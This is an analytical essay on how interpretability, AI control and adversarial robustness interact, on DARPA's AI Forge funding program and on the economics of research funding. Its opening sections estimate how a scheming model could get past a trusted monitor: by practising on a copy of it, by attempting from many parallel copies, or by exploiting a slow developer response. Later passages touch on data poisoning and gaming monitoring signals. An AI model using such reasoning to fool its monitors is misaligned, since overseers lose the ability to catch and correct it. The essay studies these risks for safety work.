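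| Chance that a try fools the monitor | Developer catches 25% of tries | Developer catches 50% of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

If V is the reduction in risk, robustness and better detection of failed attempts are substitutes. Doubling the monitor's robustness reduces the risk by 1.9 percentage points when failed attempts are caught at the lower rate, but by only 1.0 at the higher rate. A developer who requires the risk to be below 1% still needs both improvements. Control therefore reduces how robust a monitor has to be, but does not remove the need for robustness.

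The reply depends on the developer noticing failed attempts. An obvious attempt to manipulate a monitor may be easy to recognise, but a subtle error in research code might pass for an honest mistake. If the developer catches only 1% of attempts, the model's chance of succeeding before it is caught rises to 0.01/0.02 = 50%.

It also assumes that the model cannot practise in secret. If it can practise 100 times on a copy of the monitor, it has a 63% chance of finding an attack that works on the copy. If half of such attacks also work on the real monitor, its first real attempt has about a 32% chance of success. KataGo's opponent had trained extensively against it. In *Adaptive Attacks on Trusted Monitors Subvert AI Control Protocols*, Terekhov, Panfilov and colleagues found that models that knew which monitor they faced could consistently get past it.

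Companies also run many copies of a model at once, so there can be many attempts before anyone reacts to the first alarm. If 1,000 copies each try once, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect it to be hard for copies to coordinate, but in this example they don't need to if one success is enough to cause serious harm. The speed of the developer's response then matters as much as the monitor's accuracy.

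Finally, the developer has to act on what it finds. Shlegeris and Greenblatt count catching a model in the act as a success because they expect the discovery to make a shutdown much more likely. If the developer stops using the model after only half of the tries it catches, the effective value of *c* falls from 50% to 25% and the risk nearly doubles, to 3.8%. An outsider who attacks a company's public service may lose even less by being caught, since a blocked attacker can often return under another identity. The argument that an attacker gets few tries is therefore more reassuring for control researchers than for a company defending its chatbot.

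### How certain developers can be about robustness

The calculation depends on *s*, which researchers have trouble measuring. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress has been slow even on simple problems such as defending against small changes to images, often because researchers did not test defences rigorously, and that the situation is worse for language models. If a developer measures *s* as 1% but a better attacker would succeed 5% of the time, the risk in the example is 0.05/0.55 = 9%, not 2%.

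Attacks on commercial AI systems, such as the tests of Anthropic's safeguards, don't give a value of *s* for control either. The attackers were people outside the system, and a jailbreak that gets detailed answers to many dangerous questions is much harder to find than a single mistake by a monitor.

Developers can pay for more robustness. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker reports that the computing power an attacker needs grows in proportion to what the defender spends on adversarial training. The speaker adds that the two amounts are on very different scales. If an attack costs $100 and the defence $1 million, the defender would have to spend another $1 million to raise the cost of the attack by $100. In such a case, limiting the number of tries an attacker gets could be much cheaper.

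### What each kind of evidence contributes to a safety case

A developer's safety case can draw on evidence from all three fields. The argument about scheming has two main parts: how likely the model is to be scheming, and how likely it would be to succeed if it were. Interpretability mostly helps estimate whether the model is scheming, while control tests mostly help estimate whether it would succeed. Robustness evidence supports the control tests because it indicates how often the model could fool a monitor.

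Suppose a developer estimates a 20% chance that a model is scheming and a 50% chance that an unguarded schemer would cause a catastrophe, for a total risk of 10%. If a control test lowers the second estimate to 5%, the risk falls to 1%. If an interpretability check instead lowers the first estimate to 2.4%, the risk falls to 1.2%. With both, the risk is 0.12%. The check removes 8.8 percentage points of risk by itself but only 0.88 when added to the control test, so the two kinds of evidence are substitutes by this measure.

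Multiplying the numbers assumes that schemers that pass the interpretability check are no better than others at defeating the safeguards. They might well be better, because passing the check and defeating the safeguards both require skill at deception. If they had a 25% chance of defeating the safeguards instead of 5%, the combined risk would be 0.6%, five times as high. This is the problem of correlated misses again, and a developer can't estimate the correlation without examples of capable schemers.

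Redwood Research considers control particularly suited to numerical estimates of safety, and notes that writers on safety cases have framed it as a "bedrock" approach to catastrophic risk. Relying primarily on control is sensible at present, because a red team's results provide a number that others can check and dispute, while nobody knows how much to lower the estimated chance of scheming when a probe finds no sign of it. But a safety case based on control fails if the trusted monitor is itself a schemer. While the monitor is too weak to scheme, tests of its abilities may be enough to rule this out, but interpretability could become necessary if developers need more capable monitors.

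The strict standard of evidence that excludes model internals also matters less if nobody writes a safety case that has to meet it. In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* (2025), Shlegeris was less enthusiastic than before about making conservative assumptions in control research. A major advantage of these assumptions is that they make safety arguments easier for others to check, but Shlegeris doubted that AI companies would publish such arguments. The same reasoning weakens the case for leaving interpretability out. A developer that only has to decide for itself how to reduce risk can reasonably add a probe that takes little effort to add and will probably work, even if a red team could build a model that evades it.

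## AI Forge, a single program for all three agendas

AI Forge puts US government funding for interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness under one program. Its managers are therefore well placed to fund projects that reinforce each other and to investigate where the fields conflict. Their first list of research challenges links the fields in several places but barely covers the conflicts. Their application rules also favour projects that fit within one field.

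### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House gave one main reason for investing in all three fields: experts often can't explain why a language model produced a specific output (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). This makes models hard to predict, and so hard to use where lives are at stake. That is mostly an argument for interpretability, and the White House doesn't claim in the passage that research in one field helps the others. It recommended a program led by DARPA with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that works with AI companies on testing. It also recommended giving the three fields priority in the next national plan for AI research, and holding a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for problems such as security flaws.

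At a workshop in January 2026, representatives of eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies agreed on the most important problems. DARPA does not list university researchers among the participants, although universities are supposed to lead the research. On June 1, DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, in collaboration with CAISI, and DARPA published 15 challenges, five for each field.

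Matthew Marge, who manages the program at DARPA, used the phrase "a unified approach" to describe combining the companies' models and computing power with the universities' research, not combining the three fields. The program's stated hypothesis, that research which competing companies can share will lead industry and government to adopt AI faster, isn't about combining the fields either. The claim that AI needs progress on all three fronts to be dependable appears in the conclusion of DARPA's guide, without evidence.

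On the day of the announcement, DARPA asked universities to describe their capabilities and rank the three fields by interest. Each university could send one response, and individual researchers could not send their own. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* invited people across the campus to contribute to its response. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and treats them as proof of urgent national demand. They are weak evidence of demand, because responding also put a university on the program's list of interested institutions. The rankings would be more informative, but DARPA's summary gives only the number of responses.

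Riverside Research administers the program. It collects short proposals, called abstracts, and passes them to a Governing Council, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. The council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners, who have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the council. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, 11 of them military or intelligence bodies, but does not name the council's members.

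In its *Request for Information* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The limit in the first cycle was $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not cloud computing. If "several" means six, at least nine of the 15 challenges will get no project in a given year, so the council's choices will matter at least as much as the list of challenges.

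By late August 2026, DARPA had closed the first cycle to applications, and GovSignals listed no active projects. A later version of the program's website listed no awards either. The program therefore has plans and rules but no results yet to show whether joint funding produces research that connects the fields.

### What the challenges cover

DARPA defines interpretability as making the "behavior, decisions, and impacts" of AI systems understandable to people. The first of the five interpretability challenges is the closest to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers are to find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions and how those mechanisms behave under stress, so that an operator can predict what the model will do. The second is to trace, without access to the model's internals, a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions. The third is to automate explanations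 for different kinds of users, and the fourth is to explain why an AI agent took a sequence of actions, including how it formed goals and used its memory.

The fifth challenge is to evaluate scientific work by AI systems that know more than human experts. This fits the definition of interpretability least, because people can check a result without explaining how a model reached it. If an AI system proposes a new material, a laboratory can make the material and measure its properties without learning anything about the system. Barez and colleagues' definition would cover the second challenge but little of the fifth.

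The difference is greater for AI control, which DARPA defines as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent. The challenges include building models that recognise when they are uncertain and ask for guidance, and keeping verifiable records of where each part of an AI system came from, including code and training data that other AI systems generated. DARPA also wants secure sandboxes that limit what an agent can do, methods for correcting an agent while it runs, and tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use.

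Only the sandboxing challenge starts from Redwood Research's assumption that the agent may be untrustworthy, although the testing challenge includes searching for signs of deception. Training a model to stop and ask whenever it is uncertain what its operator wants would be a success under DARPA's definition, but it would not constrain a scheming model, which may correctly identify what the operator wants and still pursue other goals. Shah and colleagues would probably classify such training as alignment, their first line of defence, rather than control.

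The sandboxing challenge also raises a practical problem for any control scheme, because checking every action before it happens can be too slow. If an agent takes 10,000 actions an hour and each check takes one second, an hour of work requires almost three hours of checking. If only the riskiest 1% of actions have to wait for approval, the delay falls to 100 seconds. The operator can review samples of the rest later, but will discover any harm from them only after it has happened. DARPA asks researchers to explore such compromises and to provide the strongest possible evidence that the sandbox is secure.

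DARPA's definition of adversarial robustness is close to the usual one, but the challenges cover much more than adversarial examples and jailbreaks. One is about malicious training data. Even a small, fixed number of manipulated files can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and developers probably can't inspect everything they collect from the internet. Others are about systems that keep learning after deployment, groups of agents in which an attacker has taken over some members, and measurements officials could rely on to certify a system.

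The remaining robustness challenge is to defend against attackers who learn from each attempt, including AI systems that make thousands of attempts per second. At that speed, the chance of a breach depends heavily on how quickly the defender reacts. If 1,000 attempts arrive every second and each has a 0.01% chance of success, a defender who blocks the attacker after one second faces about a 10% chance of a breach. After a minute, the chance is over 99%. Shlegeris has replied to critics of control that an attacker may get few tries before someone notices. That would offer little reassurance here unless the defender's response were automatic.

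### Where one field draws on another

Several challenges depend on methods or results from another field:

| Challenge | What it draws on | Direction of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting agents while they run (control) | Interpretability tools to trace an agent's logic, and steering through activations | Interpretability to control |
| Building steerable models (control) | Representation engineering, which changes how a model represents information internally | Interpretability to control |
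| Tests that predict real performance (control) | Interpretability findings as part of the evidence for deployment, and red-teaming | Interpretability and robustness to control |
| Explaining agents' actions (interpretability) | Alarms from a monitor, which researchers then investigate | Control to interpretability |
| Automating explanations (interpretability) | Continuous checks that explanations do not become a means of deception | Robustness to interpretability |
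| Defending against adaptive attackers (robustness) | Monitoring a running system and matching the response to the risk | Control to robustness |

DARPA does not present the last two as links between fields, but the methods overlap. It links interpretability and control more explicitly. For example, when a monitor detects that an agent has departed from its intended behaviour, DARPA wants interpretability tools to produce testable hypotheses about the cause. These tools would help diagnose the problems the monitor detects, so the two are likely to be complements.

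None of the robustness challenges mentions a model's internals. This gap is surprising, because the probes companies use to detect misuse are the best evidence that research on internals can support robustness. It may be deliberate, since AI Forge is supposed to avoid duplicating commercial work and companies already pay for these probes. A team could still propose a probe as a defence against adaptive attackers. But DARPA does not ask whether robust models are easier to explain, as robust image classifiers often are. It also does not directly ask how well a monitor resists manipulation by the model it watches, which largely determines how much robustness AI control requires.

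Several of the listed links also require white-box access. DARPA promises universities access to advanced models but does not say whether they will be able to read or change the models' activations. In the first cycle, GovSignals told applicants to estimate the computing power or "model credits" they would need. Credits for using a company's model usually provide only black-box access, which is enough to trace failures from outside but not to steer the model through its activations. Researchers could use open-weight models instead, but their findings might not apply to the companies' most capable models.

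DARPA's challenge on predictive tests could show how much the fields reinforce each other. The tests are meant to support a broader argument for deployment that includes interpretability, monitoring and containment. To measure what each contributes, researchers would have to test the same agent with and without each safeguard. Suppose an agent causes 100 failures with no safeguards, 20 in a sandbox, 40 with an interpretability tool that raises alarms, and 15 with both. The tool prevents 60 failures by itself but only five once the sandbox is in place, so the two are close substitutes. Researchers who studied the sandbox and the tool in separate projects would report reductions of 80 and 60 failures and miss the overlap. DARPA does not ask for such a comparison, but a team could include one.

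### Conflicts missing from the challenges

None of the challenges in DARPA's guide is about dual use. A team that scales up causal interpretability might discover something like the refusal direction, which helped defenders understand a safeguard and made it easier for attackers to remove. AI Forge's licensing policy makes this a practical concern, because it says teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone who obtains the code reuse and modify it. A licence does not determine when a team has to publish, and the contracts may include safeguards. But neither DARPA's guide nor GovSignals' answers to applicants includes a procedure for deciding whether a finding is too useful to attackers to release in full.

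The risk of training on a monitoring signal is also missing, although it directly affects the challenge of building steerable models. DARPA wants such models to come with indicators that give people verifiable evidence that they follow an operator's intent. If a developer keeps training a model until the indicators look good, the model may learn to satisfy the indicators without following the intent, much as Google's model learned to mention fewer of its shortcuts. A proposal would be stronger if it reserved some indicators for checking and never trained on them.

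Correcting an agent while it runs avoids this problem at first, because changing its activations for one task does not change its weights. The problem would return if the developer trained the model on records of the corrections, since the model could then learn to avoid triggering them.

DARPA comes closer to the issue in two places. In the challenge on automated explanations, it warns that fluent but false explanations could make people trust a system too much, and asks for constant verification. In the challenge on predictive tests, it notes that capable agents may recognise a test and game it. In both cases a signal stops being reliable, but DARPA does not mention that the developer's own training could be the cause.

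Continual learning also creates a conflict between robustness and control. DARPA considers the benefits of systems that learn during use to outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to protect them from malicious data. But even a system that learns only from honest data changes after its developers have tested it. If a red team spends three months failing to get past the safeguards around a model that updates every day, the model will have had about 90 updates by the end. A control evaluation would have to cover every model that the updates could plausibly produce, or the developer would have to keep repeating the evaluation. In the robustness challenge, DARPA asks for ways to prevent long-term degradation, but does not discuss how continual learning affects evidence about control.

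The conflict DARPA discusses most is between safety and performance. It wants sandboxes that don't make agents less effective, corrections that don't disrupt fast-moving operations, and defences that leave a system usable. That emphasis makes sense for a military customer, who may switch off a safeguard that gets in the way. It also means a project is more likely to measure how much a safeguard hinders the user than how it affects the usefulness of another safeguard.

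### One abstract, one challenge, one field

In the first cycle, a university could submit only one abstract, which had to address one challenge in one field. If it sent several, only the first to meet the requirements would count. The rule probably keeps the number of proposals manageable, but it has two effects on projects that combine fields.

First, researchers have to present a joint project as a contribution to a single challenge. They can use methods from elsewhere, and for some challenges they would have to. A control team that wants to steer an agent through its activations has an obvious challenge to apply under. A project mainly about how two fields affect each other is harder to place, such as a test of whether adversarial training makes a model's activations harder for a probe to read. The result would matter to all three fields, but it would not by itself produce a better explanation,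 safeguard or defence. A council looking for progress on one challenge may well prefer a proposal that promises one of those.

The rule also makes research groups at the same university compete with each other. A university with strong interpretability and robustness groups has to pick one to lead an abstract, and its administration has to endorse the choice. The other group can join, but the shared proposal still has only one official challenge and five pages for the main text.

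Other rules make collaboration easier. A researcher can co-lead any number of abstracts, including those of other universities, and joining another university's proposal does not count against the one proposal their own university may submit. An interpretability specialist could therefore work on control projects at two other universities while leading an abstract at their own. Leaders and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Redwood Research could not lead a project because it is not a university, but a university could bring it in as a partner if Riverside approved. National laboratories cannot take part.

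The Governing Council could also offset some of the rule's effects, because it sees proposals from all three fields. Suppose one team proposes a tool for diagnosing agents' mistakes and another proposes a monitor to detect them. Each project is worth 10 alone, but together they are worth 30. Two unrelated proposals are worth 12 each. The council can fund only two proposals. It will pick the unrelated pair, worth 24, if it scores each proposal separately, but the complementary pair, worth 30, if it considers combinations. Separate committees for each field would be more likely to miss the complementary pair.

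Once projects are funded, the shared forum and open licences should help teams use each other's work. A control team could test a probe from an interpretability project on its own agents without negotiating for the rights. Timing may be a bigger obstacle, since projects last only 12 months and a control team that needs a finished probe may have to wait for a later funding cycle. New calls for proposals should come about every six months, so a team could plan a follow-up while the first project is still under way.

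### The revised list

DARPA said from the start that it would revisit the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a later version of the program's website, showed a second list, with nine challenges instead of 15 and a fourth field called AI assurance. (CAISI had also changed its name, to the one in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.)

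| Field | Challenges in the second cycle |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predicting emerging failures; establishing what caused them |
| Control | Enforcing limits on agents; verifying steerability as goals and conditions change; controlling AI systems that do research autonomously |
| Adversarial robustness | Protecting missions from adaptive attackers; keeping AI secure and available after a compromise |
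| Assurance | Verifying scientific results that exceed human expertise; maintaining evidence for a system's reliability over time |

The new list moves the evaluation of scientific results from interpretability to assurance, which fixes one oddity of the old list. The AI Action Plan had also treated evaluation as a separate topic, while the old list spread it across all three fields. The assurance challenge on reliability over time could cover research on systems that keep changing after testing, including those that learn during use.

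Interpretability now has two challenges instead of five, both about failures. They cover whether people can detect a failure early enough to act, establish its cause and find out how to correct it. A monitor that reads an agent's activations would fit well, even though many control projects have the same purpose. The new wording therefore brings interpretability closer to control, but it less clearly includes work on how models represent information when there is no failure to investigate.

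The new challenges also seem broader, judging by their titles, so the limit of one challenge per abstract, if it still applies, should exclude fewer joint projects. Under the first interpretability challenge, for example, a team could propose to predict an agent's failures from its activations and test whether the predictions stay accurate under attack. But none of the nine titles mentions dual use or the effects of training on a monitoring signal, so researchers who want to study those conflicts would still have to fit them into a project about something else.

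## How shared funding affects which questions get asked

A joint program can change research in three ways. It can pay researchers to change topic, which should bring more people into each field but won't necessarily link the fields. It can reward proposals that fit its categories, which should produce more work within each field and less on how the fields affect one another. It can also introduce researchers who would not otherwise have met, which should lead to more joint projects and might reveal conflicts between the fields.

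DARPA hopes to use AI Forge to "steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities needed for national security, and to make the research less risky for companies to invest in. AI Forge has no results yet, so the best evidence on how funding changes research comes from other sciences, mainly medicine.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to work on a slightly different topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets medical researchers propose almost any topic but also issues calls for work on particular ones. Myers used a text-matching algorithm to compare these calls with scientists' earlier papers, then looked at who applied.

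A larger pot of money attracts more rivals, which discourages some scientists from applying, so a simple comparison understates the effect of money. Myers corrected for this. In one version of the model, which used about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, the average chance of applying was 5.5 in 10,000. Raising the money by one standard deviation, a typical difference between calls, added 4.1 in 10,000 with the correction and 2.4 without it. Raising the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work by one standard deviation added 17.5 in 10,000.

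A 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that shifting a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation would take an extra $1 million a year, a fourfold increase in funds. One standard deviation is a small change. In one of Myers's examples, a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys could next work on a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, or a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses, with these projects spaced one standard deviation apart. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call had about 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

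The published abstract states the $1 million cost in expected funding, and by that measure AI Forge looks like a weak incentive. If 100 universities apply and six win $1.5 million each, an application is worth $90,000 on average. On these figures, the program would mostly attract people who already work close to one of its challenges.

But changing topic probably costs less in AI. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a robustness researcher who moves into interpretability can keep using the same processors and much of the same software. The leader of an AI Forge project also only has to commit 20% of their time, according to GovSignals, so they can continue their existing work. NIH staff told Myers that they often used targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio. Part of the price of changing topic may therefore have been due to scientists finding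 the new topics unattractive, which is less of a problem for fields as popular as interpretability and robustness.

Targeted grants could have a lasting effect on the few researchers who win them. Myers (2024) reports in a set of lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, that winners' changes of direction persisted and that targeted grants led to at least as many publications as ordinary ones. Researchers who change field also bring their methods with them. Someone who has spent years attacking image classifiers might start attacking probes, which would link two fields even if the funder had only asked for better probes.

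### Long grants, short grants and risk

The length of a grant and the funder's response to failure also influence which questions researchers choose. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit, funds people instead of projects. It appoints them for five years, typically renews the appointment at least once and lets them change direction. The first review is lenient, and anyone who fails a review gets two more years of funding while looking for another source. A typical grant from the US National Institutes of Health lasts three to five years, pays for a project with defined deliverables and is hard to renew after a failure.

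HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%, and of papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment by 35%. The increases at both extremes suggest that these scientists were taking bigger risks. The keywords of their papers also became more novel.

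Azoulay and colleagues open with the case of Mario Capecchi. In 1980, NIH reviewers liked two of the three projects in Capecchi's application and recommended dropping the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all the effort into it anyway, and shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting techniques in 2007. The case shows that choosing safe projects can mean missing an important discovery, but not how often risky projects fail.

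The estimates may also be too high. HHMI did not choose people at random, and its appointees gained money, status and contacts as well as time. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and questions whether a model built around a small elite would work on a larger scale.

AI Forge is more like the NIH system than HHMI's because its projects last 12 months, address one challenge each and end in a demonstration. If the finding applies here, teams will prefer questions that are sure to produce something they can demonstrate. Building a better monitor is a safer choice than testing whether adversarial training makes monitors less reliable, because the test might find no effect.

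Grant length by itself probably matters less in AI than in biology because AI experiments can be faster. If a biology experiment takes six months and an AI experiment takes one, a three-year biology grant allows six attempts in a row and a one-year AI grant allows 12. Faster experiments are less able to make up for a funder's low tolerance for failure. Unsuccessful applicants can submit revised ideas to AI Forge later, but only if the ideas match that cycle's challenges, and DARPA rewrote the whole list after the first cycle. A researcher therefore can't rely on the program to support a question that takes several years to answer.

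### Proposals that cross fields

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals that researchers submitted to an Australian government grant scheme over five years. Applicants had to divide each project among official research codes, for example 60% genetics and 40% biochemistry. Bromham and colleagues used these percentages to give each proposal a score *d*, from 0 for a single field to 1 for an even split between very different fields. Their fitted line for the chance of success is

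p = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403d)).

This gives 20.5% for a proposal in one field and 14.7% for one with the highest score. The pattern held after controlling for main research field, type of institution and number of investigators.

They could not determine the cause. Interdisciplinary proposals might be worse on average, or less focused. Bammer suggests in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded* that reviewers trained in one discipline may be poorly equipped to judge how a project would combine several.

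This penalty should be small for a project that combines interpretability and robustness. The score rises with the difference between the fields, so a collaboration between biologists and artists scores much higher than one between biochemists and geneticists. Two branches of machine learning are at least as close as biochemistry and genetics. If a project combining them scored 0.1, the formula would give it a 19.9% chance of success, almost the same as a project in one field.

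A program can still discourage joint projects through its application form. The Australian applicants could divide a project among several codes, while AI Forge's first call made each team choose one field. Before that call, in June 2026, the University of Colorado Boulder asked its researchers which of the three fields their work supported, although they could name more than one. Universities could also influence the call for proposals. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, told them that their responses would directly inform it.

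### How separate the fields were beforehand

Bringing people together is more valuable the less contact they had before. Toner and Acharya studied that contact indirectly in 2022 with a map that groups research papers by how they cite one another. They found three clusters with substantial robustness research, containing 6,154 papers, and two with substantial interpretability research, containing 5,004. The largest robustness cluster was almost entirely about adversarial examples.

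The separate clusters suggest that papers mostly cited work in their own field, but Toner and Acharya did not report how often the two fields cited each other. Their map also predates AI control. The third area they searched for was reward learning, or teaching AI systems what people want. A newer map would have to include control to show how separate the three fields were when AI Forge began.

Other evidence suggests that researchers were already connecting these fields without a joint program. By 2018, researchers were testing whether robust image classifiers are easier to interpret, and AI companies were using probes against jailbreaks before AI Forge made any awards.

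Toner and Acharya also suggest two influences on research other than grants. The prestige of adversarial examples may have drawn attention away from related problems. And the European Union may have produced so much interpretability research because its 2016 privacy law seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. These are only hypotheses, but a change in research after June 2026 could likewise have causes other than AI Forge.

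Findings also spread between fields without anyone planning it. In the lecture slides, Myers summarises a 2019 study of NIH funding in which half of the patents resulting from extra money were for diseases other than the intended one. AI findings should spread at least as easily, because researchers put most of their papers and much of their code online. A control team can use a probe described in a paper without meeting its inventors.

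Conflicts between research areas are less likely to be noticed when teams are funded separately. A robustness team has little reason to check whether its training method makes another team's probe less accurate, and the people who built the probe may never try it on the retrained model. A program that funds both teams could ask them to run that test. This is probably the best argument for joint funding, although nobody has shown that such programs uncover more conflicts.

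### How other funders divide the field

Research could reasonably be divided into categories other than AI Forge's. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) called for research on understanding and evaluating unexpected AI behaviour, securing hardware and infrastructure, and preparing for a world with many AI agents. Interpretability and control could both contribute to the first goal, so a researcher would have less need to choose between them.

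In 2025, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical AI safety research on 21 topics. It grouped tests of AI control with research on jailbreaks and listed activation monitoring as a separate topic, so it was inviting work on two of the links between the fields. It also asked for research on whether models encode hidden reasoning in their written text, which is relevant to the conflict between training on a signal and using it for monitoring.

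The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which also began in 2025, organises much of its agenda by academic discipline. It invites specialists in subjects such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, alongside researchers in interpretability and control. This could bring new methods into AI safety, but it does more to connect the field with other disciplines than to connect the field's existing branches with each other.

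Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), started from a single approach, which was to use a mathematical model of the world to prove that an AI system's actions carry an acceptably low risk. If this worked, developers would have less need to understand the system's internals, so the program is partly an attempt to find a substitute for interpretability. Neither UK program has a separate category for conflicts between the three fields.

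This variety limits how much any one funder can distort research. Butos argues in *Nonneutralities in Science Funding* that funding always affects the direction of science but is much more likely to distort it when the money comes from few sources. AI Forge is also fairly small. Six awards a year, each at the first cycle's limit, would cost $9 million, while Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call. A project that fits none of AI Forge's categories may therefore find money elsewhere, though possibly not the access to companies' models that DARPA promises.

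### The dispute over military funding

Early in 2026, a smaller DARPA-funded project offered six alignment researchers a team of engineers for two weeks each. It started an argument over whether people who work on AI safety should accept military money.

Critics object that armed forces are among the most likely to misuse AI, and that making a military system do what its operator wants makes it a better weapon. They think an AI system should also have firm principles of its own, such as respect for the law, and that military funding reduces alignment to obedience. DARPA's definition of AI control gives this criticism some support. It is about reliably carrying out human intent, so a system that faithfully carried out an unlawful order would count as a success.

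Defenders reply that militaries will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, so a boycott would only make those systems less safe. They add that militaries have unusually strong reasons to avoid systems with hidden goals, and that the disputed project was basic science, in the same official category as grants from the National Science Foundation. DARPA makes a related argument for AI Forge, saying the problems it targets are "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them brings companies no immediate profit.

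Economic theory gives some support to the claim of neglect. In a 2011 model by Daron Acemoglu, which Myers's slides describe, a scientist who improves a technology before anyone wants it may lose the reward to someone who improves it further. Society benefits whoever wins, but the risk of losing the reward leads scientists to put less effort into such work than would be best for society. A patient funder can correct this. It is less clear how much of AI Forge's research would otherwise go undone, because companies already fund some of it, including probes.

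If armed forces will build AI anyway, a boycott would not stop them, but it doesn't follow that helping them makes the world safer. They may also use AI systems more as the systems become more reliable. If the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5% while missions rise from 1,000 to 3,000, failures increase from 10 to 15. This is a realistic concern for AI Forge because DARPA expects its research to speed up adoption.

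A funder can narrow a field even when all the research is basic and public. The defence that the work is basic science is stronger for AI Forge than for most military projects. According to GovSignals, the program requires all proposed work to qualify as fundamental research and expects teams to release their results under open licences, so civilian developers could use the same tools. But whether a model follows its operator's instructions and whether it refuses unlawful ones are both basic questions, and a program that pays only for research on the first will get more answers to it. A team could reduce this problem with little extra work by testing for both in the same experiment.

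### How to measure AI Forge's effect

It is too early to measure how AI Forge has affected research. A later study could compare teams that narrowly won awards with teams that narrowly lost. Only counting the papers that link the three fields before and after June 2026 would not be enough, because AI research was changing quickly anyway. Suppose the share of papers that test one field's method in another rises from 10% to 25% among the winners and from 10% to 20% among the losers. The awards would then account for 5 of the 15 percentage points by which the winners' share rose.

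This comparison would still miss part of the effect, since the losing teams may also have changed their plans to match DARPA's challenges. It would also measure the effect of receiving money rather than of funding three fields together. To measure the latter, DARPA would have to vary the rules, for example by randomly allowing half of the applicants to address two fields in one proposal and limiting the other half to one. The think tank IFP has proposed experiments of this kind at other science agencies. In one, the NIH would randomly choose which review panels get "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer fund a proposal that the others would reject.

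An experiment that looked only at funded projects would take many years, because with about six awards a year, a single unusual project would change the results by 17 percentage points. Comparing all the proposals would be faster. If 100 teams applied, independent readers could record which proposals set out to test a link or a conflict between fields, without knowing which rule each team had followed. If 20 of the 50 teams under the freer rule did so, compared with 10 of the 50 under the one-field rule, that would be fairly good evidence that the one-field rule discourages such questions. The readers should count links and conflicts separately, because a program could easily encourage teams to share tools without encouraging anyone to look for ways one field's methods harm another's.
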